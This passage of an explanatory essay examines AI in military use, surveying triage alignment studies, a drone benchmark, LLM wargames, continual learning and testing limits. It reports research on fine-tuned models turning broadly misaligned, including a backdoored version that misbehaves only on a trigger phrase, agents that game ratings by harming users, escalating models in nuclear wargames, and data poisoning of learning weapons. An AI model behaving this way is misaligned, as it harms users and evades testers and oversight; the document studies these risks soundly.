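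McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff. Participants first answered triage questions that measured attributes such as how much weight they gave to a patient's own responsibility for the incident. They then saw decisions from several AI decision-makers and rated how much they trusted each one. When they had to choose between an AI aligned with them and an unaligned baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Kitware had said the programme's second phase aimed to raise this figure from 60% to 85%.

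Alignment had a weaker link with trust, with a correlation of about 0.23. That is roughly 5% of the variation in trust, so most of a medic's trust in a decision-maker depends on other things. When people are forced to choose, even a small preference can produce a large majority.

These results show that developers can steer a language model towards a particular person's priorities, at least on the few attributes researchers have chosen and measured. This matters for fidelity because it replaces some of the model's defaults with priorities the user recognises. But a medic may prefer a machine that shares her mistakes. A triage profile is also much simpler than a commander's intent for one night, which changes when the helicopter takes off. British researchers ran a related trial in October 2025, described in Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. Participants learned only afterwards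 that the "medic" whose decisions they had judged was an AI. Dstl had not published the findings when it announced the trial in March 2026.

### A drone that found its targets

A second DARPA programme, ASIMOV, is trying to build tests for whether autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms. DARPA (2024) calls adherence to commander's intent a key part of the work and lists seven contractors. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

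*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) gives a first idea of what such tests can find. This benchmark tested a simulated drone that had to find and report military assets such as a mobile radar. The paper credits DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but several of its authors work at Kitware, which has an ASIMOV contract. Others work at Duality AI, which made the simulator and announced that it was working with Kitware on the programme (Duality AI, 2025).

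The team broke five principles of responsible AI into 135 things that a simulator can check, such as whether the drone detects a particular vehicle. They ran the drone in 215 configurations that varied its direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and how many civilians were around and how close they were. It was good at recognising civilians and enemy vehicles and people, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held back, even in the easier configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

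The drone classified the bystanders correctly, so poor vision doesn't explain this. The paper's conditions for engagement concern how confident the detection is, whether the drone has seen the object from several angles, and whether the label stays the same from frame to frame, but none concerns bystanders. Any officer would have assumed that a civilian standing beside the radar matters, but the drone's planning software, which builds on earlier work on missions with incomplete plain-language instructions, did not supply the missing rule.

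A buyer who compares drones only by their benchmark scores could choose the worse one, because the score is the lowest difficulty among the checks a drone passed in a run and ignores the checks it failed. Suppose a behaviour depends on two checks, with difficulties of 30 and 80. A drone that passes both scores 30, with 100% confidence. If it fails the easier one, its score rises to 80 and the confidence falls to 50%.

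### Language models in wargames

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published a simulation in which copies of a single language model ran eight fictional nations. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from sending messages and making peace to invasion and nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The team ran the simulation with each of five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and started it from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

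All five models escalated unpredictably and tended to build up arms, even from the neutral starting scenario. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model by far was GPT-4-Base, which had not been tuned to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its explanation for one nuclear strike included the line "We have it! Let's use it." Nobody would use that version for military staff work, but comparing it with the others shows that training the user never sees made more difference than the scenario's wording. Even the tuned models were not reliably peaceful.

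Those models are long obsolete. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar exercise in early 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers through a crisis. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move and announced what it would do. It chose its real action separately, so it could bluff. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one.

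In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose a concession, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 looked restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when the game had a deadline, so a tester who ran only open-ended games would have badly misjudged it.

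Fewer studies compare models with people. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models simulating teams of such experts. The two groups broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its simulated players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the outcome, which suggests that a sentence of description may not be a reliable way to adjust a machine's conduct.

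Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues looked at consistency instead. They repeatedly asked five models for free-form recommendations in a crisis and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. All five gave inconsistent answers. Rewording the request without changing its meaning also shifted the answers, even at settings that remove most of the randomness. Two officers who meant the same thing could therefore get different advice because one wrote "respond firmly" and the other wrote "give a firm response".

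A simulation of this kind can prove that a model can produce a certain action when given a certain text. It can also isolate a cause, as Payne's deadlines did. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model would act that way in a real headquarters, where staff argue with the machine's advice. No army has announced plans to let a language model launch nuclear weapons. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and all of them share one designer's rules and prompts. A model given something resembling a strategy game may also play to win, as players in its training text would. If the designer wanted to know how a responsible leader behaves, that would be a mild case of specification gaming.

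These experiments also don't directly measure fidelity. An aggressive move departs from the intention only if the person giving the order wanted restraint, and in most of these games nobody recorded what the leader wanted. Sahoo's test has gaps, but it does have the panel write down the intention first. A wargame in which officers record their intent in advance and later grade the model's moves against it would be more useful to a commander than another wargame that counts nuclear strikes.

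### Training for one purpose, changing another

Suppliers usually make a model for military work by fine-tuning a general one, which means training it further on a smaller set of specialised examples. This adjusts the same weights that govern everything else the model does, so it can also change behaviour far removed from the examples.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. The examples included nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model gave alarming answers to a set of unrelated open questions about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or offering dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

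One control experiment used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples to use in a security class. The model trained on these showed no such effect, so the code itself was not the cause. In the original experiment, training seems to have reinforced a general readiness to harm the person asking, because that also made the flawed replies more likely. In another version, the bad answers appeared only when the question contained a trigger phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

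Other teams soon reproduced the effect. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI traced it to internal patterns associated with villainous characters in the training text. They found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it, so the problem can be easy to fix if somebody notices it. The effect is well established, but its size depends heavily on the model and the data.

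Whether military fine-tuning has a similar effect is largely untested. The security-class experiment gives some reason for optimism, since examples in which a lawful order explains the violence might not teach a model to be malicious in general. Careless examples are a greater worry. If the supplier's data include many engagements recorded as successes even though the gun fired close to civilians, the model could learn an indifference to civilian safety that later affects its advice on evacuating the town. This is a guess based on civilian experiments, and nobody seems to have published a test of it.

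The closest published work comes from EdgeRunner AI, which sells military language models. In 2025 it fine-tuned an open OpenAI model on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. It reported that the model mostly matched or beat GPT-5 on military questions and lost almost nothing on general benchmarks. The result is mildly reassuring because one of these benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Betley's misaligned models had done worse on it. But the company was reporting on its own product, and a malicious model could pass the other benchmarks, which test knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

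In a later study, EdgeRunner addressed the opposite problem of models refusing legitimate military questions. Some models refused nearly all the questions that army veterans had written for the test. The company then altered the weights of a military model to suppress refusals. The model answered a much larger share of the questions but did slightly worse on other military tasks. A medic who needs to know how to treat a blast injury would welcome the change. But the tendency to refuse was one of the model's defaults, and a commander would want to know what else changed when it was suppressed.

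### Doctrine and the dispute over reliability

The new US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, forecasts that AI will initiate actions while humans monitor them. According to NDTV, it also says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It warns against over-relying on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. In June, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, to support battle management and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the network would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. How agents affect one another is a further problem, especially when they keep learning.

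By then the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, one of its main suppliers, whose models it used on classified networks and in operations against Iran. The company refused to let the models be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted contracts to permit "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Lee says the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Hegseth called the company's stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles".

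Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement, which rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Transformer considers that limit rather weak. OpenAI argues that its models will run only in data centres, and that a weapon making its own decisions in real time would need the model on board. By May the Pentagon had deals with seven companies. Anthropic did not object to every military use of autonomy, since it reportedly submitted a pitch for the voice-controlled swarm prize.

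The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Amodei made a claim about reliability, which tests could in principle settle. Hegseth's reply was about who decides how the armed forces use a product they have bought. A Pentagon official later told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If so, Amodei's worry would be premature but not refuted. Neither side's reported statements included test results. The published studies partly support the worry, but none put a language model in a weapon or compared one with a tired crew with forty seconds to decide.

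*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that reliability is a good standard for an AI that classifies objects but a poorer one for an AI that proposes plans, because in planning the combined performance of people and machine matters more. At the base, this would mean testing the commander and the model as a pair, including his vague sentences. Reliability still matters for any step that the model carries out alone. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

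It is unclear how much human judgment US policy now requires. Human Rights Watch wrote in March that a January memo had apparently dropped the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The June report carried by NDTV describes the requirement as still in force and says a presidential memorandum had just given the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy.

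## Learning that continues in the field

No weapon in service is publicly known to learn while in use, so evidence about the likely effects of such learning comes mainly from mathematics, civilian robots and language models.

Suppose the base's turret does learn in use. An input $x_t$ arrives, such as a radar track with a camera image. The program, with its current parameters $\theta_t$, produces an action $a_t$: it fires or holds fire. Later a signal $s_t$ comes back, perhaps a soldier's report that the wreckage was a hostile drone. A learning rule $U$ then changes the parameters, with $\eta$ setting the size of the change:

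$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,U(x_t, a_t, s_t)$$

The next track therefore meets a slightly different program.

The designers' intention shapes this cycle only through the learning rule and the signal, and the signal may be missing or wrong. The enemy has a lot of influence over the inputs. The turret's actions also limit what it can learn, because an object it does not fire at leaves no wreckage to inspect. A change that improves its response to one object can worsen its response to another.

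### Errors that nobody reports

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The turret adjusts only one thing, the match score it requires before firing. After each shot that appears correct, this threshold falls by one step, so the turret fires a little more readily. After each reported error it rises by 99 steps. Let $q$ be the share of shots that are wrongful and $r$ the share of those errors that somebody reports. The average change per shot, in steps, is

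$$99rq - (1 - rq) = 100rq - 1.$$

If a lower threshold means more wrongful shots, the threshold stops drifting when this is zero, which happens at

$$q = \frac{1}{100r}.$$

If people report every error, the turret settles at 1% wrongful shots. If they report only a quarter of the errors, it settles at 4% under the same rules. In both cases, its log contains one reported error per hundred shots. If people report fewer than one in a hundred errors, there is no balance point, and the threshold falls as far as the software allows.

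Reports can go missing for ordinary reasons. The owner of a friendly drone may never learn who shot it down, and wreckage may burn or land where nobody can collect it.

Roboticists use rules very like this one. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, start from a method that moves a threshold $h$ by

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \gamma(\text{err}_t - \alpha),$$

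where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the error rate the designers will accept, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha$ at 1%, an error raises the threshold 99 times as far as a success lowers it. In their robot, the threshold sets how wide a range of human actions the program treats as plausible, and a wide range makes it ask for help. The long-run error rate approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of inputs.

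That result requires feedback every time, which a robot's human teacher rarely gives. Zhao and colleagues therefore change the threshold only when feedback arrives, and divide each change by the probability of receiving it. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) describes the same correction for a related method.

The turret in the illustration goes wrong because it counts silence as success. Ignoring silence would help only if silence were equally likely after good and bad shots. Suppose crews confirm 80% of correct shots and report 20% of wrongful ones. The threshold then balances when $0.8(1-q) = 99 \times 0.2q$, at about 3.9% wrongful shots, which is hardly an improvement. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the probability of feedback may depend on the robot's observations. At the base it would also depend on whether the shot was a mistake, which is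 information the program doesn't have.

A long-run guarantee still allows frequent errors early on, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robots work for a limited time. Suppose one step is 0.0001 of the match score and the threshold starts at 0.95. With full reporting, the turret can make at most 15 wrongful shots in its first 1,000, whatever flies past, but six of them could come in the first 100. The total is limited because each error pushes the threshold towards 1, where firing stops.

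### Data from the enemy

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre distinguishes several ways to attack an autonomous system without destroying it. They include hacking, spoofing, which means sending false data, and behavioural hacking, which exploits the system's predictable reactions. False data can make any such system act wrongly during an attack, but if the system is still learning, the data can also change how it acts after the attack ends.

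Limiting the average error rate gives little protection here. Suppose the turret fires at 100 doubtful objects a month and keeps wrongful shots to 1%, so it hits one friendly aircraft. The enemy then adds 900 cheap, easily recognised decoys, and the turret correctly shoots them all down. The 1% limit now allows ten wrongful shots out of 1,000, and all ten could be at doubtful objects. In that case, the overall error rate would be unchanged, but a doubtful object that the turret fires at would be ten times as likely to be friendly.

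False reports could do the opposite. Six reported errors in a row would raise a threshold of 0.95 above 1. The turret would then stop firing, and since it learns only from its shots, it would never receive the evidence that could lower the threshold.

Mathematicians have begun to study such conditions. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) considers a case in which an adversary may choose the data and the program learns the right answer only if its own list of candidate answers included it. The aim is again to control the long-run error rate, so a commander would still need to ask which errors make up the average.

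### Learning one task and losing another

Fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviour, and it can also erase earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues measured this on real robot arms controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They taught the model five tasks one after another, using 500 human demonstrations of each, and scored it from 0 to 100 with credit for partial success.

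The model that learned five tasks in sequence finished with an average score of 31.4, compared with 86.9 for separate models that had each learned a single task. It scored 85 on the task it had just learned, but 20 on the first and 0 on the second. The result was similar for a series of five two-armed tasks, where the model trained in sequence averaged 38.3 and the separate models averaged 88.0.

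When the team mixed stored demonstrations of earlier tasks into the new training, a method called experience replay, the final average rose to 97.2 in both series. Storing 2% of the demonstrations prevented a net loss on the earlier single-arm tasks, while storing 0.2% led to a loss of about nine points. Revisiting the old examples too rarely also hurt performance, with a loss of about 21 points when only 5% of training batches came from the store.

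*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports results fairly close to these, although its title suggests otherwise. In simulated tasks, large models that had already trained on broad data forgot much less than small ones when both replayed some old examples. With a fifth of the old data kept for replay, one large model lost under 3 percentage points of success on average, compared with roughly 13 to 25 for three small ones. Without replay, the large models lost between 56 and 76 points. A few steps of further training restored the lost skills, but that would help a developer with time to retrain the model more than a crew under attack.

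Whether replay works for the turret depends largely on which examples it stores. Suppose it has recorded 10,000 tracks, ten of which show the medical helicopter, and it keeps a random 2%. The chance that it keeps none of the ten is about $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. The program could then replay old data every night and still lose its ability to recognise the aircraft the commander most wants to spare. Developers can prevent this by choosing the examples deliberately, provided they know which rare cases matter.

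The robot experiments are good evidence about forgetting, but they cover only part of the process of learning in the field. People supplied correct demonstrations throughout, and nobody tried to mislead the robots.

Language models also forget older knowledge when they are trained on new facts. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, published in October 2025, describes teaching a model new facts and then testing it on older general-knowledge questions. The paper reports that the model's score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When training updated only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11% and the model learned just as much.

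In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method on a much smaller model and found a less favorable trade-off. The model's score on a medical exam rose by 2.5 percentage points, while two measures of its older abilities stayed within about one point of their original values. Models trained with the other methods forgot more but also learned more. A designer may therefore be able to limit forgetting only by accepting slower adaptation.

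### Learning without changing a weight

A program with frozen weights can still learn if it is given summaries of its earlier work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on a large language model. Over three rounds of ordinary programming work, the agent summarised strategies from its earlier attempts, and the researchers then added those summaries to its input. Nobody attacked the agent or trained it on harmful material, but the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

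In another experiment, the team wrote 40 short histories of past actions and their ratings, then gave leading models a new case. In more than 60% of the cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had earned good ratings before but harmed the user or the organisation they were serving. One model, acting as a medical assistant, told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had earned good ratings with earlier patients. This is specification gaming that develops after deployment. The researchers had written the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the figure shows that the failure is possible but is weaker evidence of how common it would be.

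At the base, a language model that received good ratings after quiet nights could learn in the same way to describe doubtful contacts as birds. The supplier could truthfully promise that the model's weights would never change, but that would not prevent this kind of learning.

Shao and colleagues let smaller models change their own weights by training on tasks the models had invented. The team tested the models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually, so anyone who compared only neighbouring versions might have seen nothing alarming. Agents that could fetch tools from the internet also failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

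### Turrets that drift apart

Copies of a frozen program have the same faults. CNAS warns that a flaw in one autonomous weapon probably exists in every copy, so armed forces must consider the damage all of them could do together. If each unit learns for itself, however, the copies gradually become different programs.

Two hypothetical turrets from the same designers go to different bases with thresholds of 0.95 and follow the rule from the illustration. Each fires 100 shots, 99 of them correct. The first base reports its one error, and the threshold ends where it began. The second base never learns of its error, and the threshold falls by 100 steps to 0.94. An aircraft with a match score of 0.945 could now fly safely past the first base and be shot down at the second.

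This makes a test on one turret weaker evidence about the others, which complicates legal review and any inquiry into an accident. The developers could pool the experience of all the turrets and send each one the same update, but then missing reports from a single base, or an enemy's decoys, would affect every turret.

### An enemy who changes tactics

Freezing the program has drawbacks too. The program can no longer adjust to a distribution shift. Colijn and Podar, who are critical of autonomous weapons in general, give the example of soldiers changing their uniforms. Suppose the frozen turret recognises 95% of the enemy's old drones but only 40% of a new design. Once four in five attackers are of the new design, it recognises 51% of all attackers. The enemy can also practise against a frozen program, since a trick that works against it will keep working.

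Zhao and colleagues' robot arm shows how learning can help. It had learned to wipe a drawn line off a surface with a straight stroke, but then its human teacher switched to a zigzag. As the teacher's movements began to fall outside the range the program predicted, the program widened that range and asked for help more often than a standard method did, and the robot learned the new stroke sooner. Only the range changed during a session. Between sessions, the team retrained the program that controlled the arm, using the teacher's answers.

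That arrangement is probably a better model for a weapon than learning after every shot. Developers who retrain quickly between versions, as some in Ukraine do, get much of the benefit and can test each version before it controls anything. Learning in use has an advantage when the enemy changes tactics faster than new versions arrive, or when jamming cuts the machine off from its developers. But a forty-second attack gives the turret too few examples to learn much from.

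If the enemy's drones also learn, more learning does not necessarily improve results. Suppose the turret can cover either the north or the south each night. It always covers the side the drones attacked the night before, and they always attack the side it left open the night before.

| Night | Turret covers | Drones attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | North | Stopped |
| 2 | North | South | Get through |
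| 3 | South | South | Stopped |
| 4 | South | North | Get through |
| 5 | North | North | Stopped |

The fifth night repeats the first. Each side responds sensibly to the other's most recent behavior, yet the turret does no better than a coin toss. A score measured against the enemy's past behavior is a poor predictor of how the turret will perform against an enemy that is adjusting to it.

Sometimes the contest produces new tactics instead of a loop. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment in which teams of simulated players learned hide-and-seek over hundreds of millions of rounds. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers learned to climb in using ramps, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The seekers then found a way to ride on top of a box and over the walls. The researchers had not known their simulator allowed this. They counted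 six stages of strategy and counter-strategy, though they had rewarded only hiding and finding.

Machines that work together can also disrupt each other's learning. Two turrets with overlapping sectors might each lose a point for every burst they fire. Each learns that it can save ammunition by leaving drones in the overlap to its neighbour, which usually deals with them. If both make that adjustment on the same night, neither turret defends the overlap.

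### Swarms

Emergent behaviour is a pattern of group behaviour that is not programmed into any individual member. Scharre notes that it can arise in swarms of simple machines that coordinate their actions, much as it does among ants or bees.

Suppose a large swarm of small drones guards the base, and each drone may turn towards a contact when it sees a neighbour do so. If every drone that turns draws $k$ others after it on average, one false alarm eventually diverts

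$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

drones, as long as $k$ is below 1. At $k = 0.8$ that is five drones, and at 0.95 it is twenty. Above 1, a false alarm can sweep through most of the swarm and leave the other side of the base open. A drone that learned to follow its neighbours slightly more readily would look almost unchanged in a test on its own.

Language models can form group habits as well. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli randomly paired copies of a model within groups of 24 to 200. Each pair earned a reward for picking the same name from a list, and each copy could remember only its own recent rounds. The groups still settled on one shared name. Some names won more often than chance would explain, even when single copies had no preference for them, so testing one copy would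 not have revealed the group's bias. A minority of copies that always picked a different name could also move the whole group to that name. These results come from a naming game, which is very different from guarding a base.

### The Flash Crash and a "flash war"

Scharre worries more about opposing systems that meet for the first time in a crisis. Rivals do not show each other their software, so neither can test how the two programs will react to each other. If the programs act faster than people can follow, a small incident could grow into a battle before anyone intervenes. Defense One (2015) called this a "flash war". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre adds that widespread military AI could make wars harder to end, and that fear of losing a race might tempt states to test their systems less thoroughly.

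Neither side could see the danger alone, because whether a fight grows depends on how both systems respond. Suppose one side's system answers each incoming shot with 1.2 shots on average, and the other's answers with 0.7. Each full exchange multiplies the firing by $1.2 \times 0.7 = 0.84$, so the fight dies down. If the second system learns that 0.9 works better, the factor becomes 1.08 and the fight grows, even though that system still returns less fire than it receives.

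Scharre and others draw a comparison with the US stock market on 6 May 2010. A mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that the contract's price fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and over the next 23 minutes the price rose 6.4%.

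Just before the pause, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing contracts among themselves. According to the regulators' report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under a rule to sell 9% of trading volume, that activity alone would call for the sale of some 2,400 more contracts. The selling program's rule looked reasonable, but it treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, even when the volume came from traders rapidly reselling to one another.

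Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. According to slides for the same study, also titled *The Flash Crash*, the fast traders traded that day much as they had on the previous three days. So the crash is evidence that programs can together produce an outcome nobody planned, even if none of them learns or malfunctions. It is not evidence about learning in the field, which could make such outcomes harder to anticipate.

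Some accounts exaggerate the speed of the 2010 crash. CNAS says the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes, but according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main indices were already down more than 4% before they fell a further 5–6%. The cause is also disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator held him partly responsible for the conditions behind the crash. If he was, behavioural hacking contributed to it.

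A spiral should develop more slowly in war than on a stock exchange. Every trading program responded to the same prices within fractions of a second, whereas two armies' weapons affect each other only through what their sensors detect and what their shots hit, and missiles take time to fly and eventually run out. However, prices recovered within the hour, while deaths in war are permanent, and Scharre points out that war has no referee who can call a time-out.

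The closest military case in his report was a friendly-fire incident. A day after the Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, and the exchange ended there. An automated aircraft and an automated battery might have kept firing at each other, but the incident is equally consistent with the view that most such encounters stop after one shot. An article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, reports that some specialists believe autonomous weapons do not escalate conflicts because they put fewer soldiers in danger, while others expect them to make unintended escalation more likely.

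The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version of stock market circuit breakers, in which software would automatically restrict AI systems when fighting passes a set intensity. A trading halt applies to everyone in the market, whereas a base that paused alone would stop shooting while enemy drones kept coming. An enemy who knew the threshold could also trigger the pause on purpose.

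## How far behaviour can be predicted before use

How much trials of a turret with frozen weights help its commander depends on what he wants to predict.

### Predictable and understandable

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A system is predictable if it does what its users expect, and understandable if they can tell why it behaves as it does. Engineers who have run a frozen network on a recorded radar track know what it will do with the same track tomorrow, even if they don't know why. A program that fires on the toss of a simulated coin is easy to understand, but its users can't predict whether it will fire next time.

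Predictable behaviour can still be unwanted, for example when an air defence system's written rule also fits friendly aircraft. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines predictability as how well one can say what a system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argues that users who do not understand a system well enough also lose the ability to predict it. This is too strong for conditions the makers have tested, since a crew can rely on a good trial record without knowing how the network works. But the record only covers conditions like those of the trials. Officers who know only the network's score may trust it in fog, which they would not do if they knew it had learned from clear-weather images.

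A commander might want to know whether an autonomous gun will fire at the next object, how often it will make a mistake, or whether it can ever fire towards the town. Nobody can answer the first question without knowing what the sensors will pick up. Testers can estimate from trials how often the gun will make mistakes, and a mathematical proof can sometimes rule out a kind of action, such as firing towards the town. UNIDIR's *Publications on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Military Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes failures of autonomous systems that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", which may be true of each individual failure even when testers can estimate how often failures happen.

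### Thirty thousand clean trials

Say the makers want to show that the turret wrongly fires at fewer than 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft. They fly friendly aircraft past it, and it spares every one. If the true chance of a wrongful shot is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The makers look for the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

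$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. To bring $3/n$ down to 1 in 10,000, the makers need about 30,000 clean trials (29,956 by the exact formula).

This means that a turret with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, not that the turret has a 95% chance of being good enough. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the makers need about 47,000 trials to make the same claim.

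The test can also reject good turrets. A turret that fails on average once in 30,000 passes, a third of the permitted rate, still has a 63% chance of at least one failure in the 30,000 trials. To have a 95% chance of no failures, it would have to be nearly 60 times better than the requirement.

Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for the commander. If 2,000 friendly aircraft pass each month, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one wrongful shot is 18% in a month and 91% in a year.

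At 40 flights a day, 30,000 trials take 750 days, so the makers will want to run most of them in a simulator. But the bound then applies to simulated aircraft and does not account for the simulator's errors.

Real flights can mislead too. If the makers fly the same helicopter past 100 times on the same clear morning, the turret will probably treat it the same way each time. In the extreme case, where all the passes in each batch of 100 turn out alike, 30,000 passes amount to only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100. Trials without any drones with broken transmitters also give no information about how the turret treats such drones, and the rate can be low overall but very high for a rare kind of aircraft. To make a claim about medical helicopters alone, the makers would need 30,000 passes by medical helicopters.

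### Tests that would take a million years

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by two NASA researchers (Butler and Finelli, 1993), makes the classic argument that testing cannot establish the very high reliability required of software such as flight controls. Such software is usually required to have a chance of failure between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ over one to ten hours. A system with a chance of $10^{-9}$ in ten hours runs for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Testers would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

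Repairing faults as they turn up does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to under 0.1% between the first repair and the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Firing only when two networks both report a hostile drone can reduce mistaken attacks, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the networks' errors are independent. If each network misidentifies 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile and their errors are independent, both will misidentify 1 in a million. But if a tenth of each network's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same mislabelled recordings, both will misidentify at least 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot confirm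 that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates. Independence seems even harder to justify for networks trained on similar data.

Butler and Finelli's argument concerns extreme reliability, though, and a limit of one wrongful shot per 10,000 aircraft is far easier to test. They accept that testers could measure very high reliability in a system that receives inputs slowly but runs quickly in tests. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops to about 1.3 years. A turret that meets some 67 friendly aircraft a day is closer to this case than a flight controller that takes ten readings a second, provided that a good simulator can replace the flights. Testers must still check whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program.

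Later work on ordinary software supports a middle position. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that measuring it is always practical. The makers can therefore estimate the turret's error rate, but they should not promise one as low as one in a billion.

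### A new version, or an enemy who has read the test

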